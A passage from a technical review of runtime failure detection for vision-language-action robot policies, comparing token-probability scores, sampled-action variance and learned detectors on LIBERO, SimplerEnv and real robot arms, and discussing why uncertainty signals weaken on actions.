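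The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and a user has only one. With nine calibration rollouts and a 20% target, the actual false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around the target. With 99 rollouts, the standard deviation is about 4 points. The false-alarm rate is an average over tasks too. If seven tasks are equally common, a rate of 14% could mean an alarm on every successful rollout of one task and none on the other six.

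None of this ensures that the alarm will detect failures. If the scores were unrelated to the outcome, a threshold with α set to 15% would flag about 15% of successes and 15% of failures.

*SAFE* also describes a crossing as a failure declared with "nominal confidence 1 − α", but the chance that the alarm is right can be much lower than 1 − α. On LIBERO-10, 85.2% of pi-0's rollouts succeeded. Suppose that, with α at 15%, an alarm flags 15% of those successes and 60% of the failures. Out of 1,000 rollouts, it would flag about 128 of the 852 successes and 89 of the 148 failures, so only 41% of its alarms would be correct.

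### Why the guarantee can fail on new tasks

Successful runs of an unseen task may have different scores from successful runs of the calibration tasks. Suppose each calibration task involves one grasp, and the new task is to move four objects into a box. The robot now has to close or open the gripper eight times instead of twice, and the samples may differ in their timing each time. A running sum of the variance would then be higher even in successful runs, and many of them would cross the threshold.

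*SAFE* sets thresholds using successful runs from seen tasks, tests them on unseen tasks, and reports that the guaranteed false-alarm rate often doesn't hold. Its learned detector stayed close to that rate for OpenVLA on LIBERO and for pi-0 in SimplerEnv, but exceeded it on the other three benchmarks. None of the other scores kept to the rate on every benchmark. These results come from a single random seed, so the size of each miss is uncertain, but the explanation that calibration and test scores come from different distributions is convincing.

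Park and colleagues argue that exchangeability holds "approximately" on unseen tasks, because their detector's average scores on successful rollouts look similar on seen and unseen tasks. Similar averages are weak evidence, since a false alarm depends on a rollout's largest deviation.

Two accuracy figures in the same paper, which weight failures and successes differently, allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rates if pi-0's overall success rate of 84.2% is assumed to apply to both seen and unseen tasks. By this estimate, the learned detector raises false alarms on about 6% of successes on seen tasks and 7% on unseen ones, well below a target that averaged 20%. For cluster entropy, the rate rises from about 16% on seen tasks to 45% on unseen ones, though the 45% is imprecise because the results vary a lot between the three random divisions of the tasks. Still, approximate exchangeability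 seems to describe the learned score fairly well and cluster entropy poorly.

The safest remedy is to set the threshold again using graded successes on the new task.

### The time cost of sampling

*SAFE* measured how much longer the policies take to generate ten samples than one. On a single NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card, pi-0 took 1.52 times as long and pi-0-FAST took 2.21 times as long. The increase is far below tenfold because the card processes the samples in parallel, using compiled code. Token scores avoid this delay, and the learned detector in *SAFE* adds less than a millisecond.

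A delay matters more when the policy plans more often. Suppose planning normally takes 0.1 seconds and the robot then spends half a second carrying out ten actions. Sampling would add about 0.05 seconds per plan for pi-0 and 0.12 seconds for pi-0-FAST. That seems tolerable for slow tabletop tasks, and the robot could avoid some of the delay by planning its next actions while it moves. OpenVLA plans after every action, so it would be delayed each time, but *SAFE* gives no timing for OpenVLA. Using more samples would also add to the delay, and STAC, a related score that compares successive plans, originally used 256.

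*SAFE* concludes that the overhead makes these scores unsuitable for real robots, but a 52% slowdown does not support so strong a claim. Because of the overhead, *SAFE* tests action variance and cluster entropy only in simulators, and Park and colleagues do the same with their sampling scores.

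## How well the scores separate failed from successful robot rollouts

Token scores usually separate failed from successful robot rollouts about as well as guessing, while agreement between sampled actions separates them moderately well. The broadest evidence comes from *SAFE*, which compared both kinds of score with detectors trained on labelled failures.

### Token scores, sampled actions and learned detectors

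*SAFE* ran OpenVLA, pi-0-FAST and pi-0 on the ten tasks of LIBERO-10, with 50 rollouts per task. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of its rollouts, pi-0-FAST in 60.2% and pi-0 in 85.2%. The other tests used a reproduction of pi-0 in SimplerEnv, with 100 rollouts on each of eight tasks, and pi-0-FAST on a real Franka arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks.

Each test held back some tasks as "unseen" to check whether a detector still works on a task without any data from that task. The unseen tasks were three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, one of the four tasks for each SimplerEnv robot, and three of the 13 Franka tasks. The published AUROCs are averages over three random splits of the tasks in the simulators and five on the real arm.

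The two learned detectors are small networks that read the policy's internal features. SAFE-MLP gives each timestep a value between 0 and 1 and keeps a running total. SAFE-LSTM, a recurrent network, keeps a memory of earlier steps and outputs a single current value between 0 and 1.

A third approach stores the features from labelled training rollouts and measures distances to them:

Score = distance to stored successes − distance to stored failures

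This detector needs labelled failures, so it belongs with the learned detectors even though it trains no network. The version in the table uses the cosine distance (based on the angle between two feature vectors) to the nearest stored examples.

These are the AUROCs on unseen tasks:

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | pi-0-FAST, LIBERO | pi-0, LIBERO | pi-0, SimplerEnv | pi-0-FAST, real Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
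| Maximum negative log-probability | 0.54 | 0.69 | – | – | 0.49 |
| Mean negative log-probability | 0.52 | 0.58 | – | – | 0.47 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.53 | 0.63 | – | – | 0.54 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.50 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.46 |
| Action variance | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | – |
| Position variance only | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.56 | – |
| Gripper variance only | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.69 | – |
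| Cluster entropy | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | – |
| Feature distance (cosine) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

On OpenVLA, none of the token scores is much better than guessing. The results are worse on seen tasks, where mean negative log-probability has an AUROC of 0.44 and mean entropy 0.45, even though *SAFE* used those tasks to choose the better of two versions of each score. Both values are below 0.5, so failed rollouts tended to score as slightly more certain than successful ones.

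The maximum negative log-probability does better on pi-0-FAST, at 0.69. The maximum beats the mean for that policy with both log-probability and entropy, as we might expect if a few uncertain tokens matter more than the average. But the same score falls to 0.49 on the real arm, with a version of pi-0-FAST fine-tuned on other data.

Action variance is more dependable, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75 in all four simulator tests. The full variance and the gripper variance give nearly the same results. Position variance is better than either on pi-0-FAST but close to chance on pi-0, so no single part of the action is best for every policy.

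Sampling scores also transfer well to new tasks. Averaged over the four simulator tests, action variance has an AUROC of 0.71 on both seen and unseen tasks, while feature distance drops from 0.81 to 0.74. A version that fits a Gaussian distribution to the stored features drops from 0.88 to 0.53 in SimplerEnv. SAFE-MLP drops only from 0.81 to 0.78 in the simulators, but from 0.87 to 0.64 on the real arm. Action variance uses no stored examples or trained weights that could be tied to the old tasks, which is an advantage for a robot that often gets new instructions.

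### Small samples and tuned settings

*SAFE* reports an average AUROC on unseen tasks of 0.62 for the best token score and 0.71 for action variance. The action variance average covers all four simulator tests. The token average covers only OpenVLA and pi-0-FAST in LIBERO, because pi-0 has no token probabilities. On those two tests, action variance averages 0.70, so its lead hardly changes. Cluster entropy drops more, from 0.69 on all four tests to 0.66 on those two.

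Variation between random divisions of the tasks is a bigger problem. On pi-0-FAST, the standard deviation across three divisions is 0.14 for maximum negative log-probability and 0.20 for maximum entropy. The 0.69 that makes token scores look useful on this policy could therefore be due in large part to which tasks were held out. The OpenVLA results vary less, with standard deviations of 0.025 for action variance and 0.01 for cluster entropy.

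For pi-0 in LIBERO, gripper variance slightly beats both learned detectors on unseen tasks, even though it needs no trained detector. Its AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.73 for SAFE-MLP and 0.71 for the other. This lead could be due to chance, because pi-0 rarely fails and only about 22 of the 150 rollouts in the three unseen tasks would be failures. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 measured on so few failures has a standard error of about 0.06, three times the gap between gripper variance and SAFE-MLP.

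*SAFE* also tuned some scores more than others on the labelled rollouts from seen tasks. For pi-0 in LIBERO, it chose between two versions of action variance but among 135 combinations of settings for SAFE-LSTM. The extra tuning could inflate the learned detectors' results on seen tasks, which is another reason to prefer the results on unseen tasks.

Cluster entropy's AUROC of 0.51 on OpenVLA is weak evidence that clustering can't work on that policy, because the method may have had too little tuning. The search covered eight distance cutoffs from 0.01 to 5 for the other policies, but only 0.01 and 0.05 for OpenVLA.

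### Longer rollouts and harder tasks

LIBERO rollouts end when the robot succeeds, so failed ones run longer, and a detector could do well just by counting steps. A running sum of entropies or variances could get some of the same benefit, because it adds up more steps in a failed rollout. *SAFE* prevents this by using only the scores up to the length of each task's shortest rollout.

A drawback of the correction is that it discards the later steps of longer rollouts. If the shortest rollout of a task takes 200 steps and the robot drops the object at step 350 of another, the drop doesn't affect the AUROC, and the detector has to find signs of trouble in the first 200 steps. The LIBERO results therefore measure early warning, and they may underrate a score that rises only when something visibly goes wrong.

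After the correction, rollouts of the same task have equal length, but lengths can still differ between tasks. A running sum tends to be higher on a task cut off at step 300 than on one cut off at step 150. If the longer task also fails more often, some of the score's apparent ability to separate failures from successes comes from the difference in length.

A score can get a high AUROC just by being higher on harder tasks. Suppose a policy fails 10%, 40% and 70% of the time on three unseen tasks, with 50 rollouts each. A score that gave every rollout of a task the same value, with the hardest task highest, would have an AUROC of 0.78 over the pooled rollouts, even though it couldn't separate failed from successful attempts at the same task.

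Some of the learned detector's success may come from recognizing tasks or starting scenes that tend to lead to failure. With pi-0-FAST in LIBERO, SAFE-MLP had already flagged 40% of the failures after the first timestep, before the robot had done anything wrong, so it must have responded to the task or the starting scene. Such a warning could still be useful, for instance to stop a robot from attempting a task it usually fails, but detecting a missed grasp is a different ability.

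The SimplerEnv test avoids both problems. Every rollout runs for the full time whether or not the robot succeeds, and each AUROC covers one unseen task for one robot. The learned detectors do best, at 0.80 and 0.85, compared with 0.74 for cluster entropy and 0.68 for action variance. The gaps are uncertain because both sampling scores have standard deviations of about 0.16 across the three divisions. Still, this is the clearest sign that the learned detectors can distinguish failed from successful attempts at the same new task.

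The real Franka test avoids them too, because all rollouts of a task have the same length and half of them fail, so recognising a hard task doesn't help. No method gets above 0.64 on unseen tasks. *SAFE* attributes the low results to the variety of the 13 tasks, which include closing a door, unfolding a cloth and pressing a button, and fail in ways that have little in common. The equal failure rates could be another reason. The test doesn't include sampling scores, so we don't know whether action variance would have done better on the real arm.

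### A second comparison using alarms

Park and colleagues repeated much of this comparison with a different measure. They set a conformal threshold for each score, raised an alarm when the score crossed it, and averaged balanced accuracy over target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. If a score's ROC curve has the usual bowed shape, its balanced accuracy at any fixed threshold can't exceed its AUROC. But these thresholds change over time, so the two measures are only roughly comparable.

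As well as OpenVLA and pi-0 on LIBERO-10, they tested pi-0.5, a later policy from Physical Intelligence, on a simulated benchmark called VLABench. Their own detector, Hide-and-Seek, is a recurrent network trained on whole-rollout labels. The main part of its training compares one failed rollout with one successful rollout at a time:

Loss = max(0, m − highest score in the failure + highest score in the success)

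With a margin m of 1 and highest scores of 0.9 in the failed rollout and 0.3 in the successful one, the loss is 0.4. The network can reduce it by scoring any one moment in the failed rollout further above every moment in the successful one, so it doesn't have to treat the good commands in a failed rollout as errors. A second loss trains the network to give higher scores after the sharpest rise in a failed rollout than before it.

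These are the balanced accuracies on unseen tasks, averaged over three divisions of the tasks:

| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | pi-0, LIBERO-10 | pi-0.5, VLABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four token scores | 0.49–0.53 | – | – |
| Cluster entropy | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| EigenScore on actions | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Feature distance (cosine) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
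| Hide-and-Seek | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The OpenVLA results agree well with *SAFE*. Token scores are again no better than guessing. EigenScore, like action variance, measures how far sampled actions spread. It is again clearly better, and so are most of the learned detectors.

The sampling scores are less consistent across policies. EigenScore beats cluster entropy by 10 points on OpenVLA but trails it by 12 on pi-0. The cluster-entropy result for pi-0 has a standard deviation of 0.16 and is much higher than its 0.55 on seen tasks, so the reversal may well be due to chance. Both scores are weak on pi-0.5.

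Pi-0 succeeds in about 84% of rollouts overall, so an alarm that never sounds would be right that often. On unseen tasks, the two sampling scores, cluster entropy and EigenScore, are right 60% and 67% of the time, while SAFE-MLP reaches 87% and Hide-and-Seek 92%. If missed failures and false alarms matter equally, having no alarm is better than using either sampling score at these settings. The sampling scores could still be worth using if missed failures were much worse than false alarms.

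Rollout length is a greater concern in this comparison. Park and colleagues count a failure as detected if an alarm goes off at any point in the rollout, and they describe no correction for length like the one in *SAFE*. If successes finish well before the time limit, a score that only counts steps would flag nearly every failure and about 20% of successes. Its balanced accuracy would be about 0.90, higher than any result in the table.

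The gap between the two SAFE detectors fits this concern. SAFE-MLP adds up its values over time, so its score can only rise during a rollout, while SAFE-LSTM's score can also fall. The two differ by at most four points in the length-corrected LIBERO tests of *SAFE*, but here SAFE-MLP leads by 9 to 19 points. SAFE-MLP also raises its alarm late on unseen OpenVLA tasks, on average 27% of the rollout's length after the failure began, as judged by a GPT-5.2 model from the videos. The two papers extract the policies' features differently, which could also contribute to the gap.

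A longer rollout has more chances to cross the threshold, so extra length would tend to help any score and can't explain why the token scores did so badly. Extra length also seems unlikely to account for all of Hide-and-Seek's lead, because that detector's score can fall and its alarms usually came slightly before the failure began.

Whether a learned detector beats a sampling score can depend on how its training uses the labels. When Park and colleagues trained the same kind of network with every step of a failed rollout labelled as a failure, balanced accuracy averaged over seen and unseen tasks dropped by about 19 points on both OpenVLA and pi-0. That would bring the OpenVLA result from 0.84 to about 0.65, no better than EigenScore.

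Another monitor, which needs no labelled failures, shows recent camera frames to Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose VLM, and asks it at each step whether the robot is failing. On OpenVLA's rollouts, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71, a little above EigenScore's 0.67. Each check took 2.3 seconds, too slow to run at every step of most tasks, but the result suggests that camera frames can reveal failures that the spread of the actions does not.

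The real-robot results look much better than those in *SAFE*. On an xArm 6 running pi-0.5, Hide-and-Seek had a balanced accuracy of 0.91 on unseen cube tasks and 0.97 on unseen kitchen tasks, compared with 0.80 and 0.88 for SAFE-MLP. However, the tasks were much more alike than those for the Franka arm. All four kitchen tasks involved putting a carrot, a toy duck or both into a bowl, and one went on to put the bowl on a plate. The policy had also been fine-tuned on demonstrations of every task, including those the detector had not seen, and each unseen test had only 40 rollouts. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how a detector would handle an unfamiliar job. The results again include no sampling scores.

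### Training a network on the token probabilities

Token scores could separate failed from successful rollouts poorly because the probabilities lack useful information, or because taking a mean or maximum discards it. To test this, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, trained a small recurrent network on the policies' token outputs and the outcomes of past rollouts. The network estimates at each step the chance that the rollout will succeed.

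The obvious way to train such a network is to compare every estimate with the final outcome. Temporal-difference training, a standard method in reinforcement learning, compares each estimate with the next one, and only the last with the outcome. For a rollout of T steps with outcome y (1 for success, 0 for failure), the loss is:

Loss = Σ (f_t − f_{t+1})² + (f_T − y)²

Here f_t is the estimate at step t, and the sum runs over all steps before the last. Suppose the network estimates an 80% chance of success at one step and 70% at the next, and the rollout later fails. The squared error between the 80% estimate and the outcome is 0.64, but between the 80% estimate and the next estimate it is only 0.01. The effect of the failure therefore moves back from the end of the rollout gradually, over many updates.

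With enough data, both methods should produce the same estimate, which is the chance of success given everything so far. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues prove that this estimate minimises the Brier score at each step. The temporal-difference method usually gives less noisy estimates when there are few rollouts, because it combines information from rollouts that pass through similar situations.

They averaged their results over 21 divisions of the tasks, far more than the other two comparisons, and cut rollouts off at the shortest length for each task when computing AUROC, as in *SAFE*. They also added UniVLA, another policy that outputs tokens, and OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm. These are the AUROCs on unseen tasks:

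| Score | OpenVLA, LIBERO | OpenVLA, real WidowX | UniVLA, LIBERO | pi-0-FAST, LIBERO | pi-0-FAST, real Franka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, maximum version | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Token probability, mean version | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Network on token outputs, trained on final outcomes | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
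| Network on token outputs, temporal-difference training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SAFE-LSTM on internal features | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The raw token scores are as weak as before. The maximum version again works best on pi-0-FAST in LIBERO, scoring 0.63 over 21 divisions, compared with the earlier 0.69 over three. That policy seems to give a weak token signal. The Franka results come from the same rollouts as *SAFE*, so they confirm the analysis but add no new evidence from the robot.

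On OpenVLA in LIBERO, the trained network reaches an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for the best raw score in the table. This is slightly better than SAFE-LSTM, which uses the policy's internal features. Ordinary training already reaches 0.72, so nearly all of the gain over the raw score comes from learning from labelled outcomes. The temporal-difference method matters more on UniVLA, where it raises the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.70.

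Francis-Meretzki and colleagues contrast this with the conclusion in *SAFE* that action probabilities aren't enough to predict failure. The results are compatible, because the raw scores are weak in both papers and the network is a learned detector. The network needs the same labels as SAFE-LSTM, but it can work without access to the policy's internal features.

It is less clear that the network is measuring uncertainty. For pi-0-FAST and UniVLA, it receives the logits for the whole vocabulary, which a language model normally computes by multiplying its last hidden state by a fixed matrix. The logits can therefore carry much of the same information as the internal features. They also indicate which action the robot is about to take. The network could learn that closing the gripper late in a rollout often precedes a failure, however certain the policy is about that action. Its good results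 show that token outputs can predict failure, but not that the spread of the probabilities is what predicts it.

The Brier scores help check calibration. On the Franka arm, where half the rollouts fail, always predicting a 50% chance of success gives a Brier score of 0.25. The raw token scores get 0.28 to 0.36 on unseen tasks, so treating them as probabilities is worse than always predicting 50%. The temporal-difference network gets 0.23, only slightly better than the constant prediction.

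The additional divisions also weaken the case for gripper variance on pi-0. In *SAFE*, gripper variance had an AUROC of 0.75 on unseen tasks, ahead of SAFE-MLP's 0.73. Over 21 divisions, SAFE-MLP reaches 0.80, and temporal-difference training raises SAFE-LSTM from 0.65 to 0.83. The larger test didn't include gripper variance, which probably wouldn't have outperformed the learned detectors there.

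### Uncertainty and the quality of successful rollouts

A robot can complete a task badly, for example by knocking over a cup on the way or dropping an apple twice before getting it into the bowl. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, tested whether uncertainty scores reflect such differences in quality. Three experts judged the quality of 908 successful rollouts from three VLAs on four tasks, and the researchers compared the experts' judgements with eight uncertainty scores and five direct measures of quality.

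Four of the uncertainty scores use token probabilities: one minus the highest probability, one minus the margin, Gini impurity and entropy, each averaged over the tokens of a step. The other four look for unstable movement. The simplest is the average change in each number of the action from one step to the next:

Instability = (1/D) Σ |a_t,d − a_{t−1},d|

Here D is the number of values in an action, usually seven. If successive commands move the hand 5 mm forward, 5 mm back and 5 mm forward, the value for forward motion changes by 10 mm each time. If every command moves it 5 mm forward, the change is zero. This score can be computed from the actions the robot takes, without sampling extra ones.

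Valle and colleagues report moderate to strong correlations between several of their measures and the experts' judgements, but their correlation analysis included only successful rollouts. These correlations are compatible with the weak token results elsewhere, because a score can track how smoothly a robot succeeds and still be poor at predicting whether it will succeed. A score that rises whenever the robot fumbles and recovers will also cause false alarms, because LIBERO counts a clumsy success as a success.

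They also found that some measures could distinguish failed rollouts from successful ones of high, medium or low quality. This is closer to failure detection, but it doesn't provide an AUROC or balanced accuracy to compare with the other results.

Valle and colleagues' results for pi-0 are a reason not to trust a policy's own confidence. Pi-0's successful rollouts were often of poor quality, even though its uncertainty scores generally indicated confidence. The token scores need particular care because pi-0 produces its movements as continuous values. For such policies, Valle and colleagues take token probabilities from the model before the stage that generates the movement, so high confidence there doesn't necessarily mean that the policy is confident about where to move the arm.

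## Why the signals weaken on actions

Perplexity separates right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, but similar formulas perform close to chance on OpenVLA's actions. At least five explanations are possible, and several could be true at once. Two of them call for opposite fixes, so it matters which ones the evidence supports.

### Entropy over bins ignores distance

Movements have a natural order, unlike words. *OAT* (2026) describes the most common way to turn actions into tokens, which is to scale each number in the action to between −1 and 1 and divide that range into equal bins. With 256 bins, each is about 0.008 wide.

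If a policy splits its probability evenly between two bins, the entropy is 0.69 nats regardless of which two they are. But the commands differ by about 0.008 if the bins are adjacent and by about 2 if they are at opposite ends. The next table converts these differences to distances for a range that covers 5 cm in each direction.

| Distribution over the bins | Entropy (nats) | Distance between the furthest commands |
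|---|---|---|
| Even split between two adjacent bins | 0.69 | 0.4 mm |
| Even split between the two extreme bins | 0.69 | 10 cm |
| Even spread over eight adjacent bins | 2.08 | 2.7 mm |

Probability spread evenly over eight adjacent action bins has three times the entropy of probability split evenly between the two extreme bins, although any of the eight would move the arm to almost the same place.

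The usual training loss ignores distance too. It is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated bin, so it stays the same whether the remaining probability goes to a neighbouring bin or to the far end of the range. *MolmoAct* (2025) points out that neighbouring bins, though related, are usually represented by unrelated language tokens. It instead gives adjacent bins symbols with similar characters. This gives training a better starting point, but the entropy formula still ignores the distance between bins.

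If token scores are weak mainly because they ignore distance, a score that includes it should do clearly better on the same rollouts. In *SAFE*, action variance scores 0.65 on OpenVLA's unseen tasks, compared with 0.54 for the best token score. But the gripper variance alone reaches 0.64. The gripper mostly chooses between open and closed, and with only two values, variance and entropy rise and fall together. The entropy of the gripper token alone might therefore do just as well. In that case, token scores would be weak because they combine the gripper token with six movement tokens, not because they ignore distance.

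A cleaner test would use OpenVLA's token probabilities to compute the variance of each number directly:

Variance = Σ P(b) x_b² − (Σ P(b) x_b)²

Here P(b) is the probability of bin b and x_b is the movement it represents. This measure needs no sampling, and it differs from the entropy of the same tokens only in how it treats distance, so comparing the two would isolate the effect of distance. The flaw in the entropy formula is certain, but its effect on failure detection is still a conjecture because *SAFE* doesn't include this comparison. The flaw also doesn't apply in the same form to pi-0-FAST, because its tokens don't stand for bins of a single movement.

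### Several motions can succeed

A robot can often pick up the objects in any order, grasp a cup from the side or from above, and pass an obstacle on either side. Demonstrations contain such alternatives, so a policy that has learned them well will produce samples that lie far apart. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that variance is therefore a poor measure of uncertainty. They use entropy instead, because a competent policy's samples should still cluster tightly around a few options.

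Suppose one policy sends five of its ten samples 20 mm to the left of an obstacle and five 20 mm to the right. Another policy is imprecise about where to put the hand, and its ten samples are spaced every 2 mm from 9 mm left to 9 mm right.

| Policy | Variance (mm²) | Entropy with 2 mm bins (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Two clear routes | 444 | 0.69 |
| Vague position | 37 | 2.30 |

The policy with two clear routes looks twelve times as uncertain as the vague policy when measured by variance, but less uncertain when measured by entropy. Römer and colleagues want the entropy ordering, and their score sums such entropies over the future timesteps in the action chunk.

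This remedy conflicts with the previous explanation. Ignoring the distance between actions hurts when the alternatives are an open and a closed gripper, but helps when they are two good routes. Neither formula includes what happens after the robot moves.

In text, semantic entropy uses an entailment test to group answers with the same meaning, so harmless differences in wording don't raise the entropy. Cluster entropy groups actions only by distance, which is a poor substitute for outcome. Routes on either side of an obstacle can be 4 cm apart and both deliver the cup, while one of two grasps 5 mm apart may hold firmly and the other miss.

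If harmless alternatives are the main cause of weak scores, uncertainty in successful rollouts should peak when the robot has a choice and fall once it has committed to one option. Römer and colleagues illustrate such peaks with STAC, the score that compares successive plans. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) shows a similar pattern in predicted paths, which vary widely at first and then converge on one point. Measurement noise can probably explain the remaining spread near that point. The early spread could mean either that many approaches work or that the models haven't learned what to do.

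These examples show that the problem occurs, but not how many false alarms it causes. The comparison of scores in *SAFE* doesn't settle this either, because cluster entropy, which doesn't penalise distant alternatives, beats action variance in only two of the four simulator tests. Researchers could test this directly in a simulator by saving the scene at a moment of high spread, carrying out each of the ten sampled actions from there, letting the policy continue, and counting how often the outcomes differ.

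### Confident errors outside the demonstrations

Imitation training adjusts a policy's probabilities only in situations that appear in the demonstrations. In other situations the policy extrapolates, and nothing in the training loss makes its distribution over actions spread out.

A missed grasp is a likely case of a policy failing without becoming uncertain. In successful demonstrations, a robot that closes its gripper around an object goes on to carry and place it. A policy that has closed its gripper on air may therefore continue in the same way, assigning high probability to every command. *SAFE* shows rollouts in which OpenVLA and the reproduction of pi-0 miss the grasp but still go on to the placing movement. It plots only its learned detector's scores for these rollouts, so we don't know whether the policies' own uncertainty stayed low.

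If confident extrapolation were the main cause, the unfamiliarity of the input should predict failure better than the spread of the outputs does. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, using LIBERO-10 and SmolVLA, a small VLA that generates continuous action chunks. They first trained it with no demonstrations for seven of the ten tasks, then added demonstrations over ten rounds. Their unfamiliarity scores compare the policy's internal features for a starting scene with its features for the training demonstrations.

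These are the rank correlations between each score and the failure rate of a task, averaged over the policies before and after the ten rounds:

| Score | Correlation with failure rate |
|---|---|
| Few demonstrations of the task (for reference) | 0.82 |
| Unfamiliarity of the features (two versions) | 0.75 and 0.77 |
| Best measure of disagreement between two trained policies | 0.75 |
| Entropy of sampled action chunks | 0.43 |
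| Token entropy | −0.09 |
| Perplexity | −0.14 |

The last two scores are a weak test of action tokens because they come from SmolVLA's vision-language part, and SmolVLA doesn't produce action tokens. It is fairer to compare unfamiliarity with the entropy of sampled chunks, the score Römer and colleagues proposed, and unfamiliarity clearly performs better.

However, the number of demonstrations of each task predicts failure at least as well as any of the scores, so the result mostly shows that policies fail at tasks they haven't practised. Among attempts at the same task after the ten rounds, the two unfamiliarity scores predicted failure with AUROCs of only 0.57 and 0.61, and the entropy scores were near or below 0.5.

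Keller and colleagues also found that, before the extra demonstrations, SmolVLA's sampled actions spread more widely on the seven tasks missing from its training data. The correlation between this spread, measured as entropy, and a lack of demonstrations was 0.64, but it fell to 0.21 once every task had some. Spread seems to respond more to a complete absence of training data than to smaller gaps.

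*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) argues that for modern generalist policies, a change in the input isn't by itself a reliable sign of failure. Keller and colleagues found this when they altered the images, instructions and robot positions. Some changes that an unfamiliarity score detected almost perfectly lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Mild image noise raised the score for the wrist camera with no observed drop in success.

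Römer and colleagues try to avoid such false alarms by raising a warning only when observations are unfamiliar and action entropy is high. They report more accurate and earlier failure predictions than existing methods in five simulated and real environments. If policies were nearly always confident when they failed, entropy would stay below its threshold and this rule would miss most failures. Its reported success suggests that confident extrapolation accounts for some failures but not most, at least in the diffusion and flow-matching policies they tested.

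### Contact, geometry and time limits

A sensible command to close a gripper can still fail because the cup is 3 mm further away than it looked or its handle is wet. Failure from running out of time is even harder to detect in any single output. If a task allows 500 steps and the robot would have finished at step 520, the rollout fails even though every command may have been reasonable.

Valle and colleagues describe successful rollouts in which the robot seemed to complete the task by luck. They note that token scores mainly measure randomness in the model's choice of tokens, not noise in the environment.

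If such details matter, repeated attempts from the same starting scene should have different outcomes. Keller and colleagues ran SmolVLA three times from each of 500 starting scenes. After the ten rounds of extra demonstrations, 44% of the variance in outcomes came from differences between runs of the same scene. Differences between tasks accounted for 27% to 37%, and repeatable differences between scenes of the same task for 20% to 25%. The 44% includes the policy's own randomness as well as physical chance, because the policy drew different random numbers in each run and so chose different actions.

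Variation between runs of the same scene limits the AUROC of any score computed before the robot moves, but the limit stays above 0.5. Suppose half of a task's starting scenes lead to success 79% of the time and the other half 21% of the time. About two thirds of the variance in outcomes is then between runs of the same scene, which is close to the proportion within tasks for SmolVLA. A score that perfectly identified the better scenes would still have an AUROC of 0.79, so unpredictable outcomes can't fully explain why the entropy scores are no better than guessing within a task.

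A score updated during the rollout also benefits from new camera images, which can show that a cup has slipped. On the same rollouts from OpenVLA's unseen tasks, the learned detectors in *SAFE* reach up to 0.73. Contact, geometry and time limits make prediction harder for these detectors too. These factors help explain why no detector is nearly perfect, but not why token scores do so much worse than a network that uses the policy's features.

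### Sampling shows what one policy has learned

Ten samples from a policy show how its learned distribution spreads, but the cause of that spread may not be ignorance. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a standard formula to separate the two. Let θ be the policy's weights, and consider all the settings of θ that are plausible given the demonstrations. The variance of an action a is then:

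Var(a) = E_θ[Var(a | θ)] + Var_θ[E(a | θ)]

The aleatoric part, E_θ[Var(a | θ)], is the variance of the action a under fixed weights θ, averaged over settings of the weights. The epistemic part, Var_θ[E(a | θ)], is how much the mean action varies across those settings. Sampling from a single trained policy estimates only the variance within that policy, no matter how many samples are drawn.

Suppose two policies trained on the same demonstrations pass an obstacle 20 mm to its left or right, with a scatter of 2 mm around each route. In the first case, both policies have learned to use each side half the time. In the second, one policy always goes left and the other always goes right, because the demonstrations don't determine which side to take.

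| Case | Spread within each policy (mm²) | Disagreement between policies (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies use either side | 404 | 0 |
| One goes left, the other right | 4 | 400 |

Sampling from either policy gives a score 100 times higher when the policies agree completely than when they have learned contradictory things.

If this were the main problem, disagreement between separately trained policies should predict failure better than the spread of one policy's samples. Keller and colleagues' results partly support this prediction across tasks. Their best disagreement score had a correlation of 0.75 with failure, compared with 0.43 for the entropy of sampled chunks, but another disagreement score reached only 0.37. Within tasks, the best disagreement score had an AUROC of 0.55. Its AUROC was 0.75 in a separate test with deliberately altered images and instructions, but that test didn't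 include the entropy scores.

A single language model has the same limitation, yet semantic entropy reaches 0.71 to 0.79 on TriviaQA. The limitation can therefore explain the drop from text to actions only if a language model's distribution reflects its ignorance better than a robot policy's does. This is plausible because pretraining penalises overconfident guesses over a very wide range of text, while robot demonstrations are far fewer and often contain several correct motions for the same scene. But none of these experiments compares the two directly, so this part of the explanation is a conjecture.

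### What the failure modes suggest

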